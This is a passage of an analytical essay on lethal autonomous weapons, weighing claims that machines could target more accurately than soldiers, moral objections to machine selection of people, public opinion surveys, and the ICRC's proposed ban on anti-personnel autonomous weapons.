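Seventeen per cent of respondents agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging their property or hitting or kicking them unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that misconduct became more frequent as stress increased.

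In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official defended the troops, saying that those who had such thoughts "did not act on them" and did not mistreat anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone. The Army did, however, treat the results as something it could change. According to the Sun Journal, officials revised their training to put more emphasis on battlefield ethics.

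The survey is good evidence that long exposure to an insurgency damages troops' attitudes towards civilians, but weak evidence about how well troops tell civilians from combatants. It asked about beliefs, property damage and rough treatment, and did not measure how often anyone shot the wrong person. A soldier who despises civilians may still recognise them correctly, and the soldiers in Kunar may have respected Afghans and still attacked the girls.

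### Arkin's argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines could do better than this. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he uses the survey to argue that armies cannot realistically expect ordinary people, even after training, to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle. He lists conditions that lead to war crimes, such as heavy losses that make soldiers want revenge, weak leadership, unclear orders and frustration with an enemy they cannot see. A machine need not have the emotions that make these conditions lead to crimes.

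Arkin also thinks a machine could hold its fire for longer because it doesn't need to protect itself. It could carry better sensors and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. He says this probably played a part when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers might also discourage abuses by recording and reporting them.

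Arkin claims only that such machines could behave better than soldiers and so save civilian lives. IEEE Spectrum quotes him as saying that if this is achievable, "there may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. CNA similarly argues that if data showed that autonomous weapons put civilians at lower risk, the legal duty to take feasible precautions could oblige a state to use them.

Arkin's most persuasive argument is that a robot can wait before firing. When a car approaches a checkpoint and ignores the signals to stop, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber, and may die if he guesses wrong. Lewis and Ilachinski report that US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in such confrontations in the first half of 2005. Soldiers tended to open fire from much farther away than self-defence required. In one case, though, a soldier whose first warning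 flare had no effect noticed that the air was hazy and fired a second flare, and the driver stopped. A robot could let every car come close enough for a proper look, and if the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier.

Armies control how long a robot holds fire, and they would still have to choose to make it wait. A commander who loses an expensive machine every week may ask for one that shoots sooner, and a robot that guards people has to consider threats to them as well as to itself.

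Arkin's measure of success is whether machines break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, but many civilian deaths involve no crime. CNA points out that the law reserves the term "war crime" for intentional acts and serious negligence, so an honest mistake like the one in Kunar would not count. A machine could eliminate revenge killings, which would be a great gain, and still kill more civilians by mistake. CNA compares this to early self-driving cars, which one study found were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate what human drivers would do.

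Arkin acknowledges the largest gap in his argument. Among the "daunting problems" that remain, he lists developing software that can distinguish targets better than existing software, especially combatants from noncombatants. A machine that can't recognise civilians doesn't benefit from being calm, because calmness helps those who can recognise a civilian but might otherwise be too frightened or angry to act on it.

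### What better aim can do

Machines have a much better record on aiming. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, sells SMASH, a rifle sight with a camera and a computer. The soldier marks a target in the sight and pulls the trigger, and the computer follows the target and lets the rifle fire only when it is pointing at the right spot. This corrects the kind of error that Hitchman measured. By his figures, any such sight could raise a marksman's hits with that rifle at 300 yards from 24 per cent to at most about 96 per cent. Real gains will be smaller when targets hide or move unpredictably, and a seller's demonstration on a range is a poor guide to how well a frightened soldier will shoot.

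Terminal guidance does a similar job for drones whose pilots have already marked a target. In its paper on Ukraine, CSIS estimated that drones flown by hand hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and that automated guidance raised this to about 70 to 80 per cent. An attack that once took eight or nine drones might then take one or two. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and the targets include vehicles and positions as well as people. Jamming and pilot skill also affect the rates, but the difference is so large that guidance very probably explains a good part of it.

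In both cases a person has chosen the target, so only accuracy improves. Better accuracy can save civilians, because a drone that misses its target explodes somewhere else, but it can't save a civilian whom the soldier or pilot has marked by mistake.

Suppose soldiers fire once at each of 100 people, 10 of whom are civilians they have mistaken for fighters. If 24 per cent of their shots hit, they will hit on average 21.6 fighters and 2.4 of the mistaken civilians. With a sight that raises their hit rate to 96 per cent, they will hit on average 86.4 fighters and 9.6 of the civilians. One in ten of the people they hit is a civilian in both cases, but the better sight quadruples the number of civilians hit. If the soldiers stopped once they had hit as many fighters as they would have with the old sight, they would on average hit no more of the mistaken civilians, and fewer stray bullets would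 hit bystanders.

### Has anyone compared machines with soldiers at choosing?

A fair test would show soldiers and a machine the same images and give them the same time to decide. The images would include fighters, armed villagers, people surrendering and wounded soldiers. Researchers would count both the protected people each side attacked and the lawful targets it let go, because counting only the first would favor a machine that never fired. They would also have to put the soldiers under realistic stress, or the test would miss the advantage Arkin claims for machines.

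Neither Arkin nor CNA cites a study of this kind. CNA recommended in 2018 that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target, which suggests that they had not yet done so. Armies may have run such trials since then without publishing them. In the Pentagon's figures for Maven, human analysts identified objects better than the software did, but the figures don't cover choosing whom to attack. Measurements support the claim that a narrow system can aim better than infantry, but the claim that it chooses whom to attack more reliably is still a prediction.

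Some people think evidence of greater precision would also settle the moral question. CEPA quotes the philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who holds that any moral difference comes from the "empirical fact about what works better", not from how far the operator is from the final decision. Her view gives researchers a reason to run a good comparison, which does not yet exist.

### A remote pilot as the rival

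Comparing a machine with a frightened rifleman may be unfair to people. A remote drone pilot has the same sensors as the machine and, being out of danger, has no need to shoot first. If most of the benefit comes from better cameras and the absence of personal danger, an army can get that benefit without letting the machine choose targets.

However, remote pilots have a worse record than we would expect from this argument. CNA reports that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft. The finding applies only to that period and place. CNA blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and thinks that the drones' excellent cameras and precise weapons led forces to become careless in their procedures.

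An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 illustrates the problem. A US special forces team had heard that the enemy was about to attack it. A Predator drone crew watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops. Analysts watching the video elsewhere told the drone crew that children were present, but the team on the ground never learned this. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

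The drone crew was in no danger and had hours to think, so fear for their lives cannot explain what they did. They seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also notes that the US Air Force inspector general concluded a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021.

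Arkin could cite Uruzgan in his favour, because a machine need not become attached to a theory. But the machine would have to be able to use the warning about the children, and a narrow system that only searches images for armed men could not. Also, the pilots stopped because of a detail nobody had told them to look for.

Software could help the pilot without replacing him. Lewis and Ilachinski propose programs that warn an operator when someone new enters the target area, when the car on the screen may no longer be the one the crew was following, or when a building carries a red cross. These programs address some of the most common causes of civilian deaths, and a false alarm usually causes only a delay. If they work, an autonomous weapon has to outperform a remote pilot who uses them.

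Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a remotely piloted drone often isn't available. Jamming cuts the link, and an army may not have enough trained pilots for thousands of drones. This is a serious military reason to use autonomous weapons, but being able to attack where a pilot can't doesn't make a machine better at choosing targets. The machine may still be an improvement over an artillery barrage, but if the army wouldn't otherwise have attacked, every civilian the machine kills is an additional death.

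### One fault in every copy

Soldiers tend to make different mistakes. One may take a hoe for a rifle at dusk while the soldier beside him sees what it is. Weapons that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If their software mistakes a type of hoe common in one district for a rifle, every drone there may treat every farmer who carries one as a target. Soldiers and drones with the same average error rate could therefore pose very different risks, because the drones' errors may all happen in one place on the same day.

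CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes two friendly-fire incidents involving the highly automated US Patriot air-defence system early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one of them, according to CNA, the system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot's operator had not been following the available information. He ordered the launchers into their operating mode, and the system fired automatically within seconds, killing the pilot. People made several of the errors, but any other battery with the same software could have misclassified a similar jet in the same way.

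Engineers can also correct a fault in every copy of a system at once, whereas an army has to teach each new group of soldiers the same lesson. CNA says that US forces in Iraq changed their procedures in 2005 to reduce civilian deaths, but did not carry the changes over to Afghanistan, where the same problems were appearing. Soldiers can improve, though, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that new guidance and other measures in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within the first year.

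A software fault can be repaired quickly only if somebody discovers it. Investigators in Uruzgan could reconstruct who had told whom about the children. A drone that cuts its link and destroys itself may leave no evidence of what its software mistook for a fighter, and until someone finds out, other drones running the same software will keep making the mistake.

### Cheap weapons and the number of attacks

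A weapon that picks the wrong target less often can still harm more people if an army uses it more. Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks and picks the wrong target in 10 of them. It then buys a cheap autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target only 4 per cent of the time, and uses it for 400 attacks. The army now picks the wrong target 16 times.

| | Attacks | Error rate | Wrong targets | Right targets |
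|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Autonomous weapon, heavier use | 400 | 4% | 16 | 384 |
| Autonomous weapon, same military result as soldiers | About 94 | 4% | About 4 | 90 |

The error rate in this example fell by a factor of 2.5, so the total number of mistakes would equal the soldiers' total at 250 attacks and exceed it beyond that.

A defender of the weapon would point to the last column, where the army now attacks 24 right targets for every wrong one, compared with 9 before. The army may also win sooner. If it wanted only the original 90 right targets, it could stop after about 94 attacks, with about 4 mistakes. Some of the extra attacks might also replace shelling that would have killed more civilians. These are fair points, but they all depend on what the army does with its new capacity, and nobody can predict that by testing the weapon.

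Recent wars give some reason to expect heavier use, since Lavender and Maven reportedly helped armies produce targets faster. An advocacy paper, ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, says that promoters of new weapons often call them more humane and precise, but that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts. The paper does not separate the effect of the weapons from the effects of commanders' rules and the location of the fighting. It still supports judging weapons by total harm as well as by error rate per attack.

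### Where the claim is most and least plausible

A narrow system is most likely to outperform infantry when a person has already chosen the target and the machine only has to hit it, as with terminal guidance. People aim poorly under stress, and machines have already improved on that.

Better discrimination is plausible in a much smaller set of cases, where the enemy wears uniforms and almost all civilians have left, so anyone would rarely be wrong about who is a fighter. The machine would also need sharp images and would have to hold its fire whenever the identification was uncertain, and the alternative would have to be a tired sentry who expects to die if he hesitates. CNA notes that American forces found the Iraqi army in 2003 easier to distinguish from civilians than the insurgents in Afghanistan, because it wore uniforms and was usually some distance from populated areas. CNA suggests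 that armies introduce autonomy first in the easiest settings, such as under water or in air defence, and move on only after learning from them. CEPA expects autonomous targeting to stay mostly where military and civilian targets are easy to tell apart.

Even at a front line without civilians, a test that left out wounded and surrendering soldiers could make the weapon look far better than infantry who take prisoners. An army would also need to test the weapon against people trying to deceive it and limit the number of attacks.

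The claim is least plausible when fighters dress as civilians and live among them, when the drone searches for hours, or when a remote pilot with a working link has time to look again. Soldiers have made many of their worst mistakes in this kind of war, so much could be improved. But a narrow system would have to rely on the same ambiguous evidence that misled them. Fear after a week of attacks would not have affected a drone over the ridge in Kunar, but if it had been programmed to attack people with weapons on their backs, it could easily have selected the same girls.

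## Is it a distinct wrong for a machine to select a person?

A thought experiment can separate objections to machine selection itself from objections to machines that perform badly. In it, a drone hunts armed fighters, kills fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, and recognises wounds and surrender at least as well as a careful infantryman. Nobody has shown that such a drone exists. Most of the people it killed would be fighters whom the law allows an enemy to kill, so any remaining wrong would be done mainly to them.

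Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised this question in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He conceded much of what Arkin claims for machines, including that they would not kill out of fear or revenge. But he argued that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, "no other consideration can justify" using them, however well they perform.

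### Someone has to decide

Heyns' argument is close to one that the philosopher Peter Asaro had made a year earlier. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about killing from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should kill a person, even a lawful target, unless someone has considered whether to take that life.
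2. Considering this requires a grasp of what death means and the ability to refrain.
3. A machine has neither.
4. When a machine selects the person, no human has considered that person's life.
5. The killing is therefore wrong, however accurate the machine is.

Asaro compares killing in war with justice in court. Due process includes the right to ask whether a rule fits one's case, and he holds that a program should not replace the people who answer that question, however well it performs. A commander may delegate the authority to kill to a lieutenant, who is also a responsible person, but not to a machine. Asaro thinks the laws of war already imply that a person must make the decision. Sari finds no such requirement in the duty to verify targets, but the moral argument could succeed even if the legal one fails.

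Artillery is an obvious counterexample to the claim that killing is wrong when the killer can't consider each victim's life. A gunner who shells a trench has usually never seen the people in it and can't consider them individually. If that made killing wrong, many deaths in ordinary warfare would be wrong too.

Asaro could answer by pointing to his requirement of a considered human decision "in each and every use of force". The gunner makes one when he decides to shell this trench now and accepts the deaths of whoever is inside. An operator who sends a drone to find armed people in a square kilometre doesn't know whether, when or where it will attack.

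This difference is smaller when the drone's task is narrower. Suppose an officer would be justified in shelling the trench, which would kill everyone there. Instead he sends a drone to the trench for one minute to attack only the people holding rifles. Everyone the drone kills would have died in the shelling, and an unarmed cook survives. It seems odd to say that using the drone was worse than shelling the trench would have been.

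To resist this conclusion, Asaro's supporters must show a moral difference between killing someone unseen and killing someone because a program classified him. They can point out that the shell kills a man because of where he is, while the drone kills him because it measured something about him and its program treated the measurement as sufficient reason to kill him. Similarly, a family that loses its house because a program scored it as a bad risk has a complaint beyond those of a family that loses its house to a flood, because nobody checked whether the score was fair to them.

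The officer could answer that if machines only execute processes, a match is no more a judgment of the man than a tripwire going off would be. But even then, people wrote a rule in advance about who should die, and nobody was there to notice that this man was an exception. This objection is more modest than Heyns', and its force depends on how often exceptions arise.

### Mercy, reflexes and the civilians a machine would spare

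The imagined drone already spares the wounded and people who surrender, so the relevant exceptions are cases where a soldier could lawfully shoot but chooses not to, as when he lets a terrified conscript run away. Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do more than that, whereas people sometimes show "grace and compassion". The same freedom also lets soldiers do less than the law requires, as the 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq suggests some do. Programmers could save the conscript too, by telling a drone to spare anyone running away, but only a person could spare him for a reason nobody had thought of beforehand.

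Supporters of the weapons add that a commander made the decision when he set the category. Heyns (2017) accepts that people remain in the wider decision-making loop, but is concerned that a computer determines whom the force is directed against. Yet the law also lets soldiers shoot an enemy soldier because he is one, whatever he has personally done, so being killed as a member of a class is a normal part of war. The difference is that a soldier applies the category to the man in front of him and can answer for doing so.

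Soldiers don't always deliberate either. A man clearing a trench may fire at a shape within half a second, and few people would say that this wrongs the enemy soldier he hits. Asaro replies that we make allowances for people under extreme stress but shouldn't treat their decisions as the standard, and that it is irresponsible to design systems that leave no one to deliberate. This explains why the frightened soldier is not to blame, but not why a drone's victim suffers a special wrong that the soldier's victim doesn't.

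The most serious reply is that refusing these weapons could let more civilians die. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, and drones would kill four. If the army refuses to use the drones because it respects enemy fighters' dignity, six more civilians die. Those six could reasonably say that their claim to live is stronger than a fighter's claim to have a human being choose to kill him. But if the wrong of letting a machine choose overrides everything else, as Heyns suggested, the army must still refuse.

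Asaro denies that armies face this choice, because software that distinguishes fighters from civilians better than soldiers do could advise the soldiers, or a remote pilot, instead of replacing them. Jammed links are one problem with this answer. It also fails if people overrule good advice and kill more civilians as a result. If they always follow the advice, their decision may become a formality. Asaro recognises this danger, and writes that a badly trained person approving a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton".

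An absolute ban on machine selection is therefore hard to defend with this argument alone. More plausibly, the lack of a human decision counts against a weapon, but saving enough lives can outweigh it. Purves and his colleagues reached a similar position in their argument about acting for the right reasons.

### The user's agency and the victim's dignity

The ICRC's ethical case also concerns what delegation does to the person who uses the weapon. The notes to a position paper by the ICRC (2021) quote its 2018 ethics study, which links three concerns: loss of human agency, diffusion of moral responsibility and loss of human dignity. The study concludes that together they could "perhaps" rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre, summarises the reasoning, which we can set out like this:

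1. People who use lethal force should act as moral agents, so there should be a direct connection between what they intend and whom they kill.
2. A person who leaves the selection to a machine intends to attack a category, but not the particular person who dies.
3. Dignity depends on how people are killed as well as on whether they are killed, and it requires a human agent behind the decision.
4. Delegation therefore diminishes both the user's moral agency and the victim's dignity.

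This differs from Sparrow's question about whom to blame. A commander could accept all the blame for a drone's attacks without having decided anything about the people it killed.

The claim about dignity has drawn the most criticism. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, report that many experts find the concept ambiguous, and that critics doubt whether victims care who or what kills them. Soldiers can also kill in horrible ways. A man who burns to death in a bunker after an enemy carefully decided to kill him doesn't obviously die with more dignity than one killed instantly by an autonomous drone.

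A defender can reply that an act can violate a victim's dignity whatever the victim feels. We think people wrong a dead man when they mutilate his body, although he will never know. On this view, the drone's victim is wronged because a machine, in the political scientist Frank Sauer's words, "has no conception of what its action means". But Heyns and Asaro already start from that premise, so the appeal to dignity seems to restate their argument more than it adds to it.

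The claim about the user's agency adds more, because it can be true even if the victim suffers no additional wrong. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, and that official authorisation and routine worsen the problem and erode moral restraint. Heyns similarly warned that leaders who risk no soldiers may use force more readily.

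Researchers could test these predictions about how people behave. The predictions also apply to missiles and remotely piloted drones, which already put distance between killer and victim. That distance may also have a benefit, since killing at close range leaves some soldiers with lasting psychological harm.

### People as data

Campaigners make a third argument, which concerns the way the weapon detects its target. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing from the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, quotes an Article 36 publication that objects to machines targeting people as "patterns of data and objects". Human Rights Watch similarly says that algorithms "reduce people to data points". The argument has four steps:

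1. Sensors turn a person into measurements, and the weapon strikes if these match a target profile.
2. Nothing else about the person can affect the outcome.
3. Settling whether someone dies in this way treats them as an object.
4. Treating a person as an object is wrong in itself, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

Reducing people to data can't be wrong in every case. An automated defibrillator measures a patient's heart rhythm, compares it with stored patterns and determines whether a shock is needed. Few people would say this degrades the patient. Soldiers also rely on sensor data, and an enemy seen through a thermal sight at night may appear only as a white smudge.

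The campaigners can answer that a defibrillator serves the patient's interests, and that the soldier knows the smudge is a man. Both answers are fair, but they mean the objection is no longer about data. It now seems to be that killing someone is wrong when nobody who understands that he is a person has considered his case, which is again Heyns' and Asaro's argument. The briefing's other concerns, such as a weapon treating a disabled person's assistive device as a threat, are about mistakes, and the imagined drone makes few.

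Campaigners sometimes also make the empirical claim that such technology leads people to see its targets as less than human and so makes killing easier to accept. Lushenko (2025) wrote in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that nobody had tested this. He and his colleagues had recently run an experiment with Americans, varying how words and pictures presented the targets of US drone strikes and whether an operator or a machine made the decision. They planned to repeat it in Israel. He had no results to report yet.

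### When a person has already chosen the target

All three arguments are much weaker against a narrow system that strikes someone a human has picked out. If an operator marks a man on a video feed and the drone follows him, a person has considered killing him, intends his death and could have refrained. The operator also knows specifically whom the drone will strike, whereas Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) bases its concern on users of autonomous weapons not knowing this.

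Other cases fit less neatly:

| Case | Has a person considered killing this individual? | Do data settle who dies? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator marks a man and the drone follows him | Yes, moments before | No, the operator does |
| An operator names an enemy commander, and the drone searches for his face for two days | Yes, but without knowing where or in what state the drone will find him | They settle whether a man is the commander |
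| A drone attacks any armed person in an area | No | Yes |
| Software lists a man as a militant, and an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds | Barely | Almost entirely |

In the search for the commander, someone has decided that a particular person should die, but nobody can reconsider when the drone finds him carrying his daughter. A rule against firing near children would save the girl, but it wouldn't replace a person's judgement about everything else that might have changed. The search therefore only partly meets Asaro's demand for an informed decision.

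The officer's 20-second approval shows that the arguments and the legal definitions do not cover the same systems. The objection to treating people as data applies almost fully to software like Lavender, though it is not a weapon, and hardly at all to a drone that follows a man its pilot has marked.

The arguments may also extend to weapons that target objects. A 2020 study that the ICRC quotes found that the ethical concerns are greater when weapons target people, but could also arise for occupied aircraft, vehicles and buildings. If a machine selects a tank, nobody has considered the lives of the crew. But the crew can't complain that a program classified them, since it classified only the tank.

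### What surveys have found

The Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899, gives public feeling some standing in the laws of war. Under its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited the clause in a 2012 report to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

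Polls that give respondents no information about the weapons' accuracy usually find more opposition than support. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 61 per cent of 18,795 people opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. In India 50 per cent supported it, and Israelis were evenly split. Human Rights Watch (2019), whose campaign drew on this 2018 poll, said it showed rising public expectations that governments would act. But people could have opposed the weapons because they expected mistakes, disliked machine selection, or disliked war.

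Experiments can separate these reasons by giving randomly chosen groups different information. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, reports one such experiment. An American convenience sample opposed the weapons by 48 to 38 per cent when the question gave no context. Support rose among people who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

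Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), she objected that Horowitz had tested only considerations that favour the weapons and left out civilian deaths and robots running out of control. She also thought that conscience means what people believe is right, not what they will accept when told it is useful. In her survey's open-ended answers, most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure conscience directly, and that politicians will frame the issue in real debates too.

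Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closer to testing the imagined accurate drone. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to choose between a remotely piloted and an autonomous drone for a UN-backed strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They gave different groups different information about how often each drone misidentified civilians as insurgents.

| What participants read about the risk | Preferred the autonomous drone |
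|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone's risk is modestly higher | About 60% |
| The piloted drone's risk is much higher | About 65% |

The percentages below the first row are approximate and calculated from the odds ratios that Rosendorf and colleagues report. The jump in the third row suggests that fear of mistakes accounts for much of the opposition. A separate sample of 300 people who received no figures guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one 37 per cent.

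Almost nine in ten people still preferred the human pilot when the stated risks were equal, so something besides accuracy also matters to them. It may not be dignity, because in another sample of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between a computer program killing someone and a pilot doing it, even though 41 per cent thought it less ethical for the program to do it.

The effect of accuracy also appears outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about risk. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

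*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. An AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions rated this system lower, but their views on military AI as a whole hardly differed from other people's. The word "defence" may have made the system sound more acceptable than a drone that hunts people.

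Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but answers also changed when the question supposed that another country was building them. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that only 21 per cent of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

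### What opinion can say about public conscience

Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon that no treaty mentions or is only a reminder to states that general principles still apply where treaties have no rule. The clause doesn't specify how to measure public conscience or whether surveys count.

If people's views do count, their reasons matter as much as the totals. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they might hit the wrong people has no objection to the imagined accurate drone. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on how strong their moral convictions are and on whether they object to the weapon's inherent features or to its results. A prohibition based on fear of mistakes could lose public support as the machines improve.

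About a third of the Americans in the 2022 experiment still chose the human pilot after reading that he was much more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Some of them may not have believed the figures. The others seem to hold something like Heyns' view, that a person should decide even if more people die as a result. This is a serious moral position with considerable support, but a minority of that size in one country is weak evidence of the dictates of public conscience.

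## Why is "weapons that target people" a disputed category?

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add a paragraph, numbered 35 bis, to the draft report of the Group of Governmental Experts. It would prohibit "in all circumstances" the development and use of lethal autonomous weapon systems that strike because of the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". A weapon could fall under the ban because of its design or because of the way an army uses it.

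The wording on presence and contact covers a device that reacts to a footstep or a warm body without classifying what it has detected. The wording on target profiles covers a drone that searches camera images for people. Because the ban includes use as well as design, it also covers a gun that fires at anything that moves, if a commander sets it up beside a footpath. The ban relies on the characterisation in paragraph 25, so it should exclude attacks on a specific target that people have chosen.

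In its paper, the ICRC describes the prohibitions it wants, including this ban, as "additional and complementary to existing IHL" (international humanitarian law), not as rules the law already contains. Russia and the United States accept that existing law applies to these weapons. The dispute is about whether to outlaw one kind of weapon in advance because armies would probably break the law with it.

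### Reasons for singling out people

In its legal argument, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. Its concern covers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, so clearing civilians from an area would not remove the risk.

However, "difficult to envisage" is a weaker claim than "in all circumstances". To get from the first to the second, a supporter also has to argue that safe situations are too rare, or too hard to tell apart from dangerous ones, to justify an exception.

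Another reason is that police forces might adopt the weapons. A soldier may normally shoot an enemy combatant on sight, but human rights law lets a police officer use force only when it is absolutely necessary, which a target profile can't establish. The CCW covers armed conflict, not riots, and the GGE on LAWS opened its December 2025 draft with the bracketed words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". A CCW ban on using the weapons would therefore not bind police officers in peacetime. The ban on developing them would do more to keep them from police, who can't buy a weapon that nobody has developed. Neither ban might cover a robot that fires tear gas, because the characterisation agreed in September, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, concerns engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

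The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread. It says experience with other weapons shows that governments and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse them, and it also mentions criminals and terrorists. This is plausible for a weapon that consists of a cheap drone and software anyone can copy. A treaty could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles from which weapons are diverted, though it won't stop a gang already willing to commit murder. The proposed paragraph is weak on supply because it covers only development and use, not production, stockpiling or sale.

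Campaigners also cite unequal error rates as a reason to ban anti-personnel systems. In comments on the draft elements, Stop Killer Robots argued that engineers can reduce algorithmic bias but cannot eliminate it, and that a ban would "remove the possibility of such biased automated killing". The ban would cover only weapons that fire by themselves, so an army could still use biased software to list people for its pilots to bomb.

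### The landmine ban as a precedent

The phrase "presence, proximity or contact" comes from the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa treaty. It bans mines designed to explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but not mines designed for vehicles. States have therefore already agreed once to ban or allow similar weapons depending on whether a person or a vehicle sets them off.

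States tightened the CCW's rules on mines in 1996, but armies could still use anti-personnel mines under conditions such as fencing and marking the minefield. Canada and other governments thought this was not enough, so they negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW within a year. The parties to the ban have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A large part of the case for a simple prohibition is that inspectors can count mines in a warehouse much more easily than they can find out whether a retreating platoon put up a fence.

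The treaty also shows that such a ban can weaken. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

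The Mine Ban Treaty still has about 160 member states, but the countries that left were among those with the most reason to think they might need mines. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would face similar pressure from the start from states that think they might need the weapons, because several armies are investing heavily in autonomy and some of them are at war.

Drones that target people differ from mines in ways that help both sides of the dispute. A mine can kill a child decades after the war, whereas a drone's battery runs out within hours. A mine can't distinguish between people, while a drone might do so to some extent. But a drone can travel to where people are. A ban on such drones would also be harder to enforce than a ban on mines, because a customs officer can recognise a mine but can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software is designed to target people.

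The precedent may also give some governments a reason to resist. The United States, Russia, India and Israel never joined the mine ban, and they might fear that the new paragraph would prohibit their mines indirectly, because the ICRC regards anti-personnel mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Paragraph 25 gives them some protection, because it covers only systems that can identify a target, and a pressure plate arguably can't. Negotiators could remove the doubt by adding a clause that leaves mines to the existing treaties.

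### Five hard cases

| Weapon | What leads it to strike | Does the ICRC's wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches for crewed tanks | The heat and outline of a vehicle | No |
| A drone that searches for moving motorbikes | The motorbike and, in practice, its rider | Unclear |
| A sentry gun that gives a warning and then fires without an operator's order | A person who stays where they are | Yes |
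| A drone that attacks radars but breaks off if it detects people nearby | A radar signal | No |
| A drone locked on to a man whom its operator has marked | The operator's choice | Probably not |

Striking a tank kills its crew, just as striking infantry kills soldiers. The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people therefore rests on how likely the target is to be legally protected from attack when the weapon arrives, not on the value of the lives lost. The ICRC wants a companion rule, numbered 36(b) bis, that would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon.

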